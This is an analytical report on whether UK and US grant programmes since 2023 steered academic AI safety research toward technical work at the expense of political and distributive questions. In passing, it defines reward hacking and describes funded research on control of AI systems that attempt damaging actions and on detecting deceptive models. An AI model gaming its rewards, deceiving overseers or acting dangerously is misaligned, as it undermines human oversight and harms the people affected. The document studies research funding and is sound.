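# Government and philanthropic grants and the academic AI safety governance agenda since 2023

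## The new grant programmes and the question they raise

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. AI governance researchers study the rules and institutions that control how people build and use those systems. Both fields include university researchers in computer science, law, economics, philosophy and politics. The fields overlap. For example, safety researchers may develop a test for dangerous behaviour that a regulator later writes into a rule.

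Since late 2023, this academic field has had new sources of money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, has opened three grant funds. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder whose programme directors design and run their own programmes, has committed £59 million to one of these, Safeguarded AI. Two American philanthropies, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), have issued their own calls for proposals. One worry is that the money has led academics to work more on tests and engineering and less on questions of power and fairness, but this causal claim could easily be wrong.

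### Four questions about one system

A city benefits office might use a language model to read applications and recommend who should get housing support. A technical question is whether its developers can retrain it so that the reasons it gives for a refusal are the ones that produced the refusal. An evaluation question is how often it recommends refusing people whom an experienced caseworker would accept. A political question is who had the authority to install it and whom a refused applicant can hold to account. A distributive question is who should bear the losses from its mistakes, which currently fall on applicants who need the money for rent, while the office and the vendor keep the savings.

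Researchers answer a technical question by building, proving or measuring something about an AI system. Evaluation means measuring what a system can do or how safely it behaves, using tests, benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) or attacks by experts. It is strictly a branch of technical work, but it needs its own name because funders often single it out. Political questions concern who holds power over AI, by what right, and how they answer for it. Distributive questions concern who gains and loses from AI, and how people should share the gains and losses.

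The boundaries between the four kinds of question are not always clear. Measuring whether the model refuses more migrants than citizens is evaluation, even if a distributive argument later depends on the result. Sorting grants by title will lead to miscounts, because labels are a poor guide to the kind of question being studied. Sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them or feel their effects, can include all four kinds. "Technical AI governance" sounds political but consists of technical work that supports rules, such as model evaluations, compute monitoring and security standards.

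Researchers also disagree about where AI safety ends. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field broadly, to include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI. All four questions about the benefits office could qualify. But the paper argues that safety researchers and governance organisations use a narrower definition in practice, and treat some research on harms as marginal or as not safety research at all. If that is right, a funder can narrow the field by labelling a call "AI safety", without explicitly excluding anything.

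### Where a funder can steer

In a directed call, the funder invites proposals on topics it has chosen. With open funding, researchers choose the topic and peers judge the quality. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, makes nearly the same distinction in *Funding modes*. Its "applicant-led" mode, which covers what the councils used to call responsive mode, lets researchers propose their own ideas. In its "targeted" mode, UKRI sets a narrower remit. Targeted funding is either "steered", where UKRI only sets the remit, or "managed", where it adds further requirements.

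For this claim, a funder steers research only if its call leads researchers to study something they would not otherwise have studied. This is different from UKRI's category and much harder to establish. AISI evidently wants to steer research, since in the Challenge Fund terms on its *Grants* page it asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants have every reason to promise this, so their promises are weak evidence that the funding changed what they study.

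Funders steer research most visibly through the topics they list. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences points applicants to a research agenda on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), measurement and oversight. Proposals need not match the agenda's questions exactly, but they must advance its aims.

Funders steer research more directly when they exclude projects. AISI's guidance for its first fund, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), uses AI-generated misinformation to illustrate what was in scope. Work on building users' trust qualified, but retraining a model to be more factual did not. This exclusion counts against the claim because it ruled out a standard kind of technical project.

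Selection criteria can narrow a call that is open to all fields. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) welcomed researchers from any field but gave priority to "concrete, actionable approaches". A historian could apply, but the criterion probably favours researchers who plan to build something. Funders also reshape bids before deciding on them. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project worked with staff on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would make a difference.

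The size and length of a grant determine what kind of work it can pay for. The Challenge Fund's £50,000 to £200,000 will support a small study. Schmidt Sciences offers up to $5 million or more over one to three years, enough for a laboratory, and its separate pilot on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) offers $300,000 to $1 million, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The form of the support also affects who can use it. Carrillo (2026) reports in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that the chipmaker announced the funding in October 2026, all of it in computing power, at $50 million a year for five years. Researchers who run experiments on models can use computing power, but legal scholars mostly can't.

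AISI pays Challenge Fund grantees monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, and expects them to attend regular progress meetings. It is easier to divide a programme of experiments into milestones than a book on whether private companies may rightfully govern AI.

Finally, a funder can change its plans after it has started spending money. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for machine-learning work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then cancelled the competition. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon provide many of the same capabilities anyway.

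### Who paid before the Bletchley summit

Before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, philanthropists and AI companies supplied much of the money that went specifically to AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post that collects earlier estimates, puts the field's funding at about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019. The 2019 figure counts only money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. The central funder was Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It has since changed its name but is still by far the biggest AI safety funder, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

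AI ethics made up only about $160,000 of the 2017 total, but it had other funders. That year the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided most of a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The fund was three times the estimate for a year of AI safety spending, though it was to last several years. So AI safety did not start out with far more money than AI ethics.

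Government spending on AI was far larger than either, but little of it was explicitly for safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put more than $800 million into AI in its 2023 financial year, across about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*. Trustworthy AI was one of four strands, and it included a programme that predates the Bletchley summit. NSF posted the call for that programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023, jointly with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures. On 31 October, the day before the summit opened, NSF announced $10.9 million for foundational research on designing and building safe learning systems. Philanthropy part-funded this directed call for technical work, which came before every programme in the table below.

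The technical leaning also predates all of these grants. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers, notably Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable AI could end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) recast such worries as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. Many safety researchers had been treating the subject as a set of engineering problems for years by the time AISI wrote its first call.

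### The programmes to late 2026

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers promised up to £8.5 million for AISI's first fund, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Schmidt Sciences named its first 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), and the UK government opened the Challenge Fund a month later. The newest programme is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a funding call on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI.

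| Date | Programme | Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59m | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| May 2024 | Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | £8.5m | Protecting society's systems from AI risks |
| February 2025 | AI Safety Science | Schmidt Sciences | $10m | Testing language models |
| February 2025 | Technical AI safety call | Open Philanthropy | About $40m | Technical safety research |
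| March 2025 | Challenge Fund | AISI | £5m | AI security and misuse |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project | AISI and partners | £15m, later £27m | Keeping AI under human control |
| Spring 2026 | Science of Trustworthy AI | Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5m or more per project | Understanding and controlling frontier models |
| Spring 2026 | Interpretability pilot | Schmidt Sciences | $300,000–$1m per project | Detecting deceptive models |
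| Autumn 2026 | Middle Powers and Transformative AI | Astralis Foundation | About $10m | Influence of middle powers over AI |

The programmes in the table are not fully independent, because some share funders. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and UKRI also back it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences as a funder of the AI Safety Fund, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If several of these calls favour the same topics, that may partly reflect the shared views of one group of people rather than separate judgements.

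The new grant programmes are also small compared with open funding. The four British programmes total about £100 million over several years. For 2026–27 alone, UKRI (2026) budgeted £815 million for applicant-led research and £885 million for strategic programmes and targeted research. British academics who dislike AISI's topics can therefore apply elsewhere, though UKRI's money has to cover every subject and these figures don't show how much of it reaches AI.

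### A claim in three parts

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts in AI safety and ethics, concludes that the field's institutions substantially influence which research agendas count as legitimate. The claim about the grants is more specific. It is that the calls favoured technical and evaluation work, that academics moved toward such work because of them, and that political and distributive work shrank as a result. The first part could be true without the others, since funders could ask for technical work and get it entirely from people who were already doing it.

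Whether the calls favoured technical work is the easiest part of the question to check, because the calls are public. The evidence is their wording at each point where a funder can steer research, weighted by the size of the fund. A sentence welcoming social science in a £5 million fund should not cancel out a technical remit in a £59 million one. The lists of awards provide a check on the wording, since a funder can invite applications from lawyers but award the grants to engineers.

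It is harder to tell whether academics shifted their research. Counts of papers by topic and year would help, as would grantees' publication records before and after their awards. The best comparison would be between winners and applicants who narrowly lost. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, leaving 41 teams with serious plans but no grant from it. If most of the 41 did the work anyway, the money had very little effect on what researchers studied. Even this comparison could miss some of the programme's influence, because the unsuccessful teams may have changed their plans in order to apply.

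Timing is also a problem, because the Alignment Project made its first awards in February 2026 and hardly any of the resulting research could have been published by the end of that year. The influence of AI companies is another strong explanation for any shift. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, a period that ended about a month after Schmidt Sciences announced its first awards. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading academic institutions. Academics who follow the most-cited work in their field would have moved toward the companies' topics with or without a grant.

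The claim that political and distributive work shrank is the one most open to a simple arithmetical mistake, confusing a smaller share with a smaller amount. Suppose academics published 100 technical and 100 political papers in one year, and 300 technical and 120 political papers a few years later. The political share would have fallen from 50% to 29%, even though the number of political papers rose. This would not be displacement, in which work on one question falls because people, money or attention moved to another. To show displacement, someone would need to find a fall in the absolute amount of political or distributive work and trace it to the grants.

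To show that the new calls took money from other research, one would have to find a budget that shrank to pay for them. UKRI's overall figures show no such cut, though totals could hide one in a single discipline. In *UKRI CEO updates the research community on areas of uncertainty*, Ian Chapman put applicant-led funding at £737 million for 2025–26, rising to £866 million by 2029–30. Applicant-led funding can also support work on political questions. University of Southampton's *From AI authoritarianism to melting glaciers* (2026) reports that a project on AI authoritarianism was one of four at the university to win European Research Council grants.

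Whether the grants have displaced researchers from work on the politics of AI depends on what the grantees did before. If a political theorist drops a book on corporate power to write evaluation standards because a grant will pay for a postdoc, that is displacement. A mathematician who takes up alignment gives up, at most, work in mathematics. AISI describes its 60 alignment projects as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and many of the people in those fields had probably never worked on the politics of AI.

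## What studies of other fields show about whether grants change research topics

Funders can rarely tell academics what to study, as the economist Kyle Myers points out in *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (2016). Instead, they change the rewards for different kinds of research, and researchers weigh the money on offer against the drawbacks of switching topic. In biomedicine, one drawback is the cost of equipment, since a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. Others are that existing expertise loses its value and that many scientists like what they already do. Economists also count the time it takes to learn a new subject, as a mathematician who takes up alignment or a political theorist who takes up evaluation would have to do.

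Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, turned this idea into a way of measuring the cost. Suppose a directed call is more expensive to enter than an open competition because it demands a change of topic. Fewer people enter it, so those who do can expect to win more money. In equilibrium the extra money just covers the extra cost:

expected award (directed) − expected award (open) = entry cost (directed) − entry cost (open)

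Economists can use this equation and data on awards to estimate a cost they can't observe. The theory also predicts that people whose work is already close to a call's topic will respond to it first.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a funder offers 20 grants of £200,000 each for testing whether AI models give dangerous advice. If 80 researchers apply and all have the same chance, each can expect £50,000 on average. Applying also takes work, mostly learning enough to write a credible bid, and applicants must do that work whether or not they win.

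| Group (invented) | People | Cost of applying | Apply? | Grants won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already testing models for dangerous advice | 40 | £5,000 | Yes | 10 |
| Working on other machine-learning topics | 24 | £40,000 | Yes | 6 |
| Recent graduates with no topic yet | 16 | £30,000 | Yes | 4 |
| Political theorists studying AI companies | 30 | £120,000 | No | 0 |

The ten winners in the first group would have tested models anyway. They relabelled their work, describing existing plans in the funder's terms, although the money may let them do more of it. Six other winners changed topic, and four are new to the field. Someone who counted grants would find 20 projects on the funder's topic and might credit the call with all of them, but it steered only ten. The call displaced some machine-learning research and no political research.

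Doubling the grants to £400,000 would raise the expected award to £100,000, which is still too little to attract the theorists. At £800,000, all 30 theorists would apply. The extra competition would lower everyone's chances, but the expected award would still be about £145,000. About five theorists would win, so the call would start to displace political work only at this grant size.

### What it costs to move a scientist

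Myers tested the theory on the US government's medical research funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists can send NIH a proposal on almost any health-related topic. NIH also issues "requests for applications", which are calls for proposals on a specific topic, each with its own budget and review panel. One was for new technologies to study the human microbiome. NIH staff told Myers that the agency issues some calls in response to pressure from Congress and others to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where it had no active grants.

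To measure how far a call was from a scientist's earlier work, Myers compared texts, using an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}$$

where $w_{j,a}$ is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. A topic gets more weight if the document uses it often and less if it is common in the literature as a whole. Two papers that both keep returning to an obscure protein therefore score as much more alike than two papers that both mention cells.

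Myers then paired each of roughly 140,000 potential applicants with each call, giving about 20 million pairs, and estimated how the chance of applying varied with similarity and the size of the call's budget. The estimate also had to account for how much competition each scientist expected. The actual number of rivals is a misleading measure of this, because a call that is appealing for some unrecorded reason attracts a scientist and their rivals alike. Myers therefore first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and the scientist's similarity to it, then added up everyone else's predicted chances to get an expected number of rivals for the final estimate.

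On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. In the versions of the analysis that put similarity and budget on a common scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in a scientist's similarity to the call raised the chance of applying by three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the budget. The effect of similarity was concentrated among the scientists closest to the call. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

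Myers's best-known result is that moving a scientist one standard deviation further from past work takes about four times as much expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure.

One standard deviation is a fairly small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be about as different from that work as a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. A project one standard deviation closer to the team's past work would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. So the fourfold increase is roughly what it would take to get virologists who would rather work on dengue to work on an immunodeficiency virus, with the same animals and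 many of the same methods.

NIH paid a much smaller premium than that. Within the same research area and period, winners of directed calls received awards about 8% larger than winners of open competitions. When Myers compared awards to the same scientist, the difference was between 12% and 22%. With premiums that small, one would expect the calls to attract mostly scientists whose work was already close to the topic. In one comparison of about 34,000 applications, new investigators also made up a smaller share of applicants to directed calls (20%) than to open competitions (26%).

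The fourfold figure has several limitations. If NIH used its calls to fill gaps, it may have picked topics that scientists disliked for other reasons, and part of the measured price would then reflect that dislike. The measure of distance also depends on wording, so some of the movement in the data could come from scientists describing similar work in the call's vocabulary. Finally, the analysis follows people who could already have applied to NIH, so it provides little evidence about students choosing a first topic.

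It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), summarising the 2018 version of Myers's paper, reports that many researchers returned to their earlier interests when the award ended. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites Myers and two later studies, from 2024 and 2026, as evidence that targeted money can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar areas. Its own results suggest that work done during such moves could have less impact.

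### New words for the same research

Rewriting a proposal takes much less work than changing a research programme, so relabelling existing work to suit funders should be common. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in health research funded by the European Union and NIH. Both funders' strategies clearly changed the descriptions, but the publications changed more moderately. The paper attributes the gap to structural constraints on how health knowledge is produced, but relabelling would lead to the same pattern. Either way, project summaries are likely to overstate how much a funder has changed research.

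Word counts can be a misleading measure of research topics even outside grant applications. *Science under Threat?* (2026) studies economics papers written after the US government restricted certain terms, including terms about gender, race and the environment, in federal grant documents and agency communications. The restriction did not cover working papers, but economists still used the terms less in them, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The paper interprets this decline as self-censorship. But it doesn't measure topics separately from vocabulary, so some economists may have studied the same topics using different words.

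Academics could likewise adjust their research to what AI safety funders seem to want without applying for a grant, and comparing winners with losers would not detect this. If political theorists start calling the same work "AI safety", a keyword count will wrongly show a shift toward safety.

Funders also relabel research. In March 2013 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Tom Coburn that restricted NSF's political science grants to projects that promote national security or the country's economic interests. Many scientists feared that NSF would give up its $10 million political science portfolio. Instead it chose to change as little as possible, according to ScienceInsider's *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013). A few weeks later it cancelled one of its two annual calls for proposals without explaining why, as Scientific American's *NSF Cancels Political Science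 Funding* (2013) reported.

*Political Science at the NSF* reports that when NSF later reorganised the programme, a senior official assured political scientists that it would go on funding the same research. By that account, the change affected only how the programme was presented, and was meant to make the research less of a target in Congress. Political scientists had lost a round of funding because of the amendment, but none of this shows that they changed what they studied. The amendment was also tied to a spending measure that expired on 30 September 2013, as the American Historical Association noted at the time, and few people would redirect a research career because of a six-month rule.

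### What scientists say they do

Interviewers can ask researchers whether the project behind a proposal changed, which text comparisons can't reveal. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers who faced stiffer competition and a concentration of funding on fewer specialties. The researchers described considerable pressure to adapt their work, but they differed greatly in how much they thought it had affected their choice of problems. An average effect like Myers's can therefore hide wide variation in how much individual researchers changed.

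Adapting the content of their work is only one of four ways researchers respond to their funding situation, according to Laudel (2023) in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*. They can also try to change the resource environment, change how they acquire resources, or change how they use them. Someone who dislikes the topics in a call may apply elsewhere, which is why Laudel, Thomas and Ramos-Vielba (2022), in *Hunting or gathering; feasting or starving?*, criticise studies that focus on single grants. Researchers respond to all the sources of money they can see in their field, so a call that would dominate a field with one funder may be easy to ignore if there are several.

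Scientists may not want to admit in interviews that they chose their topic to get funding, and some may exaggerate the pressure because they want more open funding. Still, *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects. That agrees with Myers about the direction of the effect, though not necessarily its size.

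### The biodefence boom

Biodefence is the case that looks most like displacement. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government put much more money into research on microbes that could serve as weapons. In March 2005 *Science* published *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), a protest to NIH's director from 758 microbiologists. According to Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding*, the signatories made up more than half of the scientists working on bacterial and fungal pathogens.

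California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reported that federal funds for research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had grown fifteenfold since 2001. Over the same period, the number of grants for research on model microorganisms unrelated to biodefence fell by 41% (UCSF, 2005). Laboratories use model organisms to learn how living cells work in general. Because the 41% refers to the number of grants, it doesn't simply reflect a smaller share of a growing total.

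NIAID, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, rejected the letter's conclusions. In its reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), it argued that the biodefence money was extra and that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without it. This is a good answer to the charge that biodefence took money from the rest of NIH, but it doesn't explain why there were fewer grants for model organisms. Extra money can still displace research if it draws scientists away from their old topics, because fewer of them then apply for grants on those topics.

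Relabelling could also account for some of the fall. The letter's figure for growth in biodefence included grants that referred to agents such as anthrax and plague. A laboratory studying how bacteria resist antibiotics could have moved from one count to the other by adding plague to its proposal and doing a few extra experiments. Finding out how much of the change was real would require comparing individual laboratories' papers from before and after 2001. The protest does show that experienced grant-holders believed the displacement was real, and Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the criticism.

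### Newcomers

Fast-growing budgets bring new people into a field as well as moving existing researchers to new topics. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Adam Jaffe describes the natural response as training more scientists and building more laboratories. Then the growth stopped and inflation began to reduce the budget's real value. Jaffe concludes that the surge hurt American life scientists. People who enter a field because of a temporary programme still need funding after it ends.

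Newcomers from other disciplines start at a disadvantage. FQxI's *Risky Business* summarises a study which found that the further researchers moved from their past work, the worse their papers did. The same was true of scientists who turned to Covid-19 during the pandemic. The effect was equal for younger and older scientists, which suggests that it comes from having to learn an unfamiliar field more than from losing a reputation.

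*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty as early as PhD admissions, where applicants who try to change discipline do worse. Those who enrol are also less likely to graduate. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the paper calls this evidence suggestive. A funder that wants political theorists to work on AI safety might therefore have more success by pairing them with safety researchers than by offering them larger grants.

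### Which findings should carry over to AI

Myers's ordering probably carries over to AI, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to biomedicine. The first people to answer a call for AI evaluations are likely to be those who already evaluate AI systems or do something very similar. The lists of awards offer a way to check this.

The fourfold price probably doesn't carry over, at least for computer scientists. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, during the rise of deep learning. Those who stuck closely to their own earlier work had less impact. They were cited less even than others writing on the same topic at the same conference in the same year, and the popularity of topics explained only about a fifth of the penalty. This doesn't prove that switching topics increases impact,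 because adaptable researchers may be better in other ways. But if staying on the same topic does reduce impact in machine learning, a funder needs to pay less to get people to move.

Topic-focused funders seem to have the most influence where research needs expensive resources, according to the literature summarised in *Integration vs segregation* (2024). Computing costs should therefore make calls for proposals on set topics more influential in experimental AI research. A university team that can't afford to run large models may take whatever topic comes with computing power, while a legal scholar is freer to ignore the call. The physicist Mark Raizen described a similar experience in Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot*. Unrestricted money from an endowed chair helped him change fields, and the new work needed no expensive equipment, which also helped.

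In Myers's model, a scientist who turns down a directed call can apply to an open competition or not apply at all, but a machine-learning researcher may also have a job offer from an AI company. A grant might then keep someone at a university without changing their topic, and a study of topics would miss that effect. Companies also hire people to test their AI models, so a young researcher may move into evaluation to help get a later job. If that researcher also had a grant, the move would be wrongly attributed to it.

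The distance between a researcher's current work and a grant's topic matters most for the claim that grants have displaced political work. A philosopher who writes about the legitimacy of corporate power works so far from model evaluation that an ordinary grant for it is unlikely to change their topic. Sociotechnical researchers work much closer to it. Someone who audits welfare algorithms and also writes about who should be held responsible for the algorithms' mistakes already has the skills to win an evaluation grant, and could take one by doing more auditing and less writing. If the new programmes have displaced political work, they have most likely done so by changing how researchers like this divide their time, which counts of people entering or leaving a field would not show.

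## What the UK AI Security Institute asked for

AISI's first grant fund was open to proposals for auditing welfare algorithms and for studying who should be accountable for their mistakes. Its third fund required applicants to explain how their project would help keep an AI system from acting dangerously. AISI opened all three of its funds within ten months, between October 2024 and July 2025, and changed its name and stated remit during that period.

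### A broad call with a technical aim

AISI opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants on 15 October 2024. It uses "systemic AI safety" to mean protecting society's systems and infrastructure from AI risks, rather than making a model safer. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the £8.5 million would come in phases. The first was worth £4 million, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. Applicants had six weeks to apply.

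*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's (AISI) set of answers for applicants, describes the scope as "deliberately broad", covering the economy, critical national infrastructure, education, media, law and health. Researchers could study how AI might damage these systems over the next two to five years, collect data on how to respond, or propose and test a remedy. AISI took an unusually open approach for a directed call. It wanted outsiders to tell it which problems mattered, and hoped to find research groups it had overlooked.

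But the same document says the programme aims to create "technical methods, tools and knowledge" to support AISI and its partners. If "technical" applies only to the methods, a history of how Britain came to regulate some earlier technology would count as knowledge, but if it applies to all three nouns, a historian had little reason to apply. Other passages support one reading or the other. AISI wanted to learn when to respond with new regulations as well as new technology, and it promised to fund sociotechnical research, but its one example of an output that governments could adopt quickly was "new technical tools".

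The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* lists 17 suggested questions under five general headings, followed by notes on ten sectors. Two of the questions come close to being political: how the structure of the AI market affects systemic risk, and how "existing power dynamics" shape people's reliance on AI. Both concern power as a possible cause of risk. An economist could fully answer the first without discussing whether a few companies ought to dominate the market.

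One of the five headings covers governance tools, "both technical and institutional in nature", but all three questions under it are technical. They concern the technical architecture that monitoring bodies would need, hardware or software for tracking risks, and circuit-breaking algorithms, which would cut a system off in an emergency, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. These questions fall under technical AI governance as this report uses the term.

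Questions about distribution are easier to find, mostly in the notes on sectors. On the labour market, AISI asked what would make workers at every income level more valuable to employers instead of less. It also raised unequal access to legal AI tools, bias in the emergency services, and the possibility that AI will concentrate control over food, water and energy. In most of these cases, AISI wanted an intervention or a way to monitor the problem. A researcher asking whether the state owes anything to workers who lose their jobs to AI would have had to present the answer as a policy to test.

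AISI told applicants that the list was incomplete and invited other ideas, so omissions matter less than they would in a closed list. The sample problem statement at the end may have had more influence than the list, because people who are unsure what a funder wants tend to copy its template. The sample is about how far people rely on AI for legal and medical advice. The gaps it identifies include a lack of metrics, a lack of standard usage monitoring, and scenario work that is still qualitative even though climate scientists have quantitative models, so an applicant who followed the sample closely would have proposed to measure something.

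The AI Security Institute was more balanced in its public introduction to the programme, which listed guidelines and "novel governance mechanisms" alongside technical solutions. Based on its text alone, this first call favoured measurement and tools but allowed research on political and distributive questions if applicants made it practical.

### The change of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

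Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. When the government launched it in November 2023, its brief included "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the loss of human control over AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. AISI had also included bias in its suggested topics for the systemic grants. Kyle may still have been right about how staff spent their time. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the announcement that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the government removed a part of the remit that the institute had never done much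 work on.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, told Fortune (2025) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle (2025) partly answered this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias and free speech elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination. He gave no budget for either, so the letter doesn't show whether bias researchers could expect as much support as before.

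When it was renamed, AISI kept evaluation but narrowed the list of harms it would evaluate. This was not a turn from political questions to technical ones, because a lot of research on bias is also evaluation. The change disadvantaged people who study discrimination, whether they worked with statistics or legal theory, and favoured people who study cyber-attacks.

The renaming also came too late to affect bids for the systemic grants, which were due in November 2024. AISI had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January. Any effect on applicants could appear only in the two later funds.

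### Four areas, then two questions

AISI opened the Challenge Fund 19 days after the renaming. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* tied the £5 million programme to the institute's "renewed security focus" and offered grants to researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas: safeguards (stopping people from misusing a model), control (preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to), alignment (building AI systems that don't try to do damage) and societal resilience.

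The first three areas are about AI systems. The fourth, societal resilience, continues the theme of the systemic grants, but as one of four priorities. AISI named the areas without prescribing methods, and it also welcomed other topics relevant to developing AI safely and securely. Legal scholars and sociologists could therefore apply, but they would have had to offer some kind of security solution.

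Three months after the launch, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced a revised list of priorities, "aligned more closely with the AISI Research Agenda". By then AISI had received more than a hundred applications. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, just under five months after it opened, according to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025). Matching the priorities to AISI's own agenda makes the fund more useful to its staff, who can use the results directly. It also gives outside researchers less influence over the research questions, although AISI had asked them to suggest questions only eight months earlier.

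The Alignment Project opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed. Its funding was £15 million at first and later £27 million, by far the most of the three. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the project to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and how to design AI systems that don't attempt such actions.

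AISI tried hard to interest people from outside computer science. It sorted its research priorities by academic discipline and told readers to go straight to their own subject. Applicants looking for further ideas could consult the agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are AI companies, so their agendas naturally concentrate on problems that arise in building AI.

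In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute says it welcomes non-technical applications, including work in governance, policy studies and international relations, if they fit the project's priorities and pass the selection criteria. That condition limits what applicants in these fields can propose. A scholar of international relations could perhaps propose a way for two countries to check that neither is running an AI system it can't control, but could not easily propose a study of whether private companies should be allowed to build such systems, because the result would help with neither of the two questions.

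AISI opened this fund to more disciplines than most technical programmes do, but its test was narrow and kept the questions technical. For the benefits office that uses a language model to recommend who gets housing support, retraining the model so that its explanations match how it reaches its recommendations would probably qualify, since people can supervise a system better if its explanations are accurate. Measuring how often it wrongly refuses people would qualify only if the errors gave evidence about dangerous behaviour. Research on who had the authority to install it, and who should bear the consequences of its mistakes, would almost certainly not qualify.

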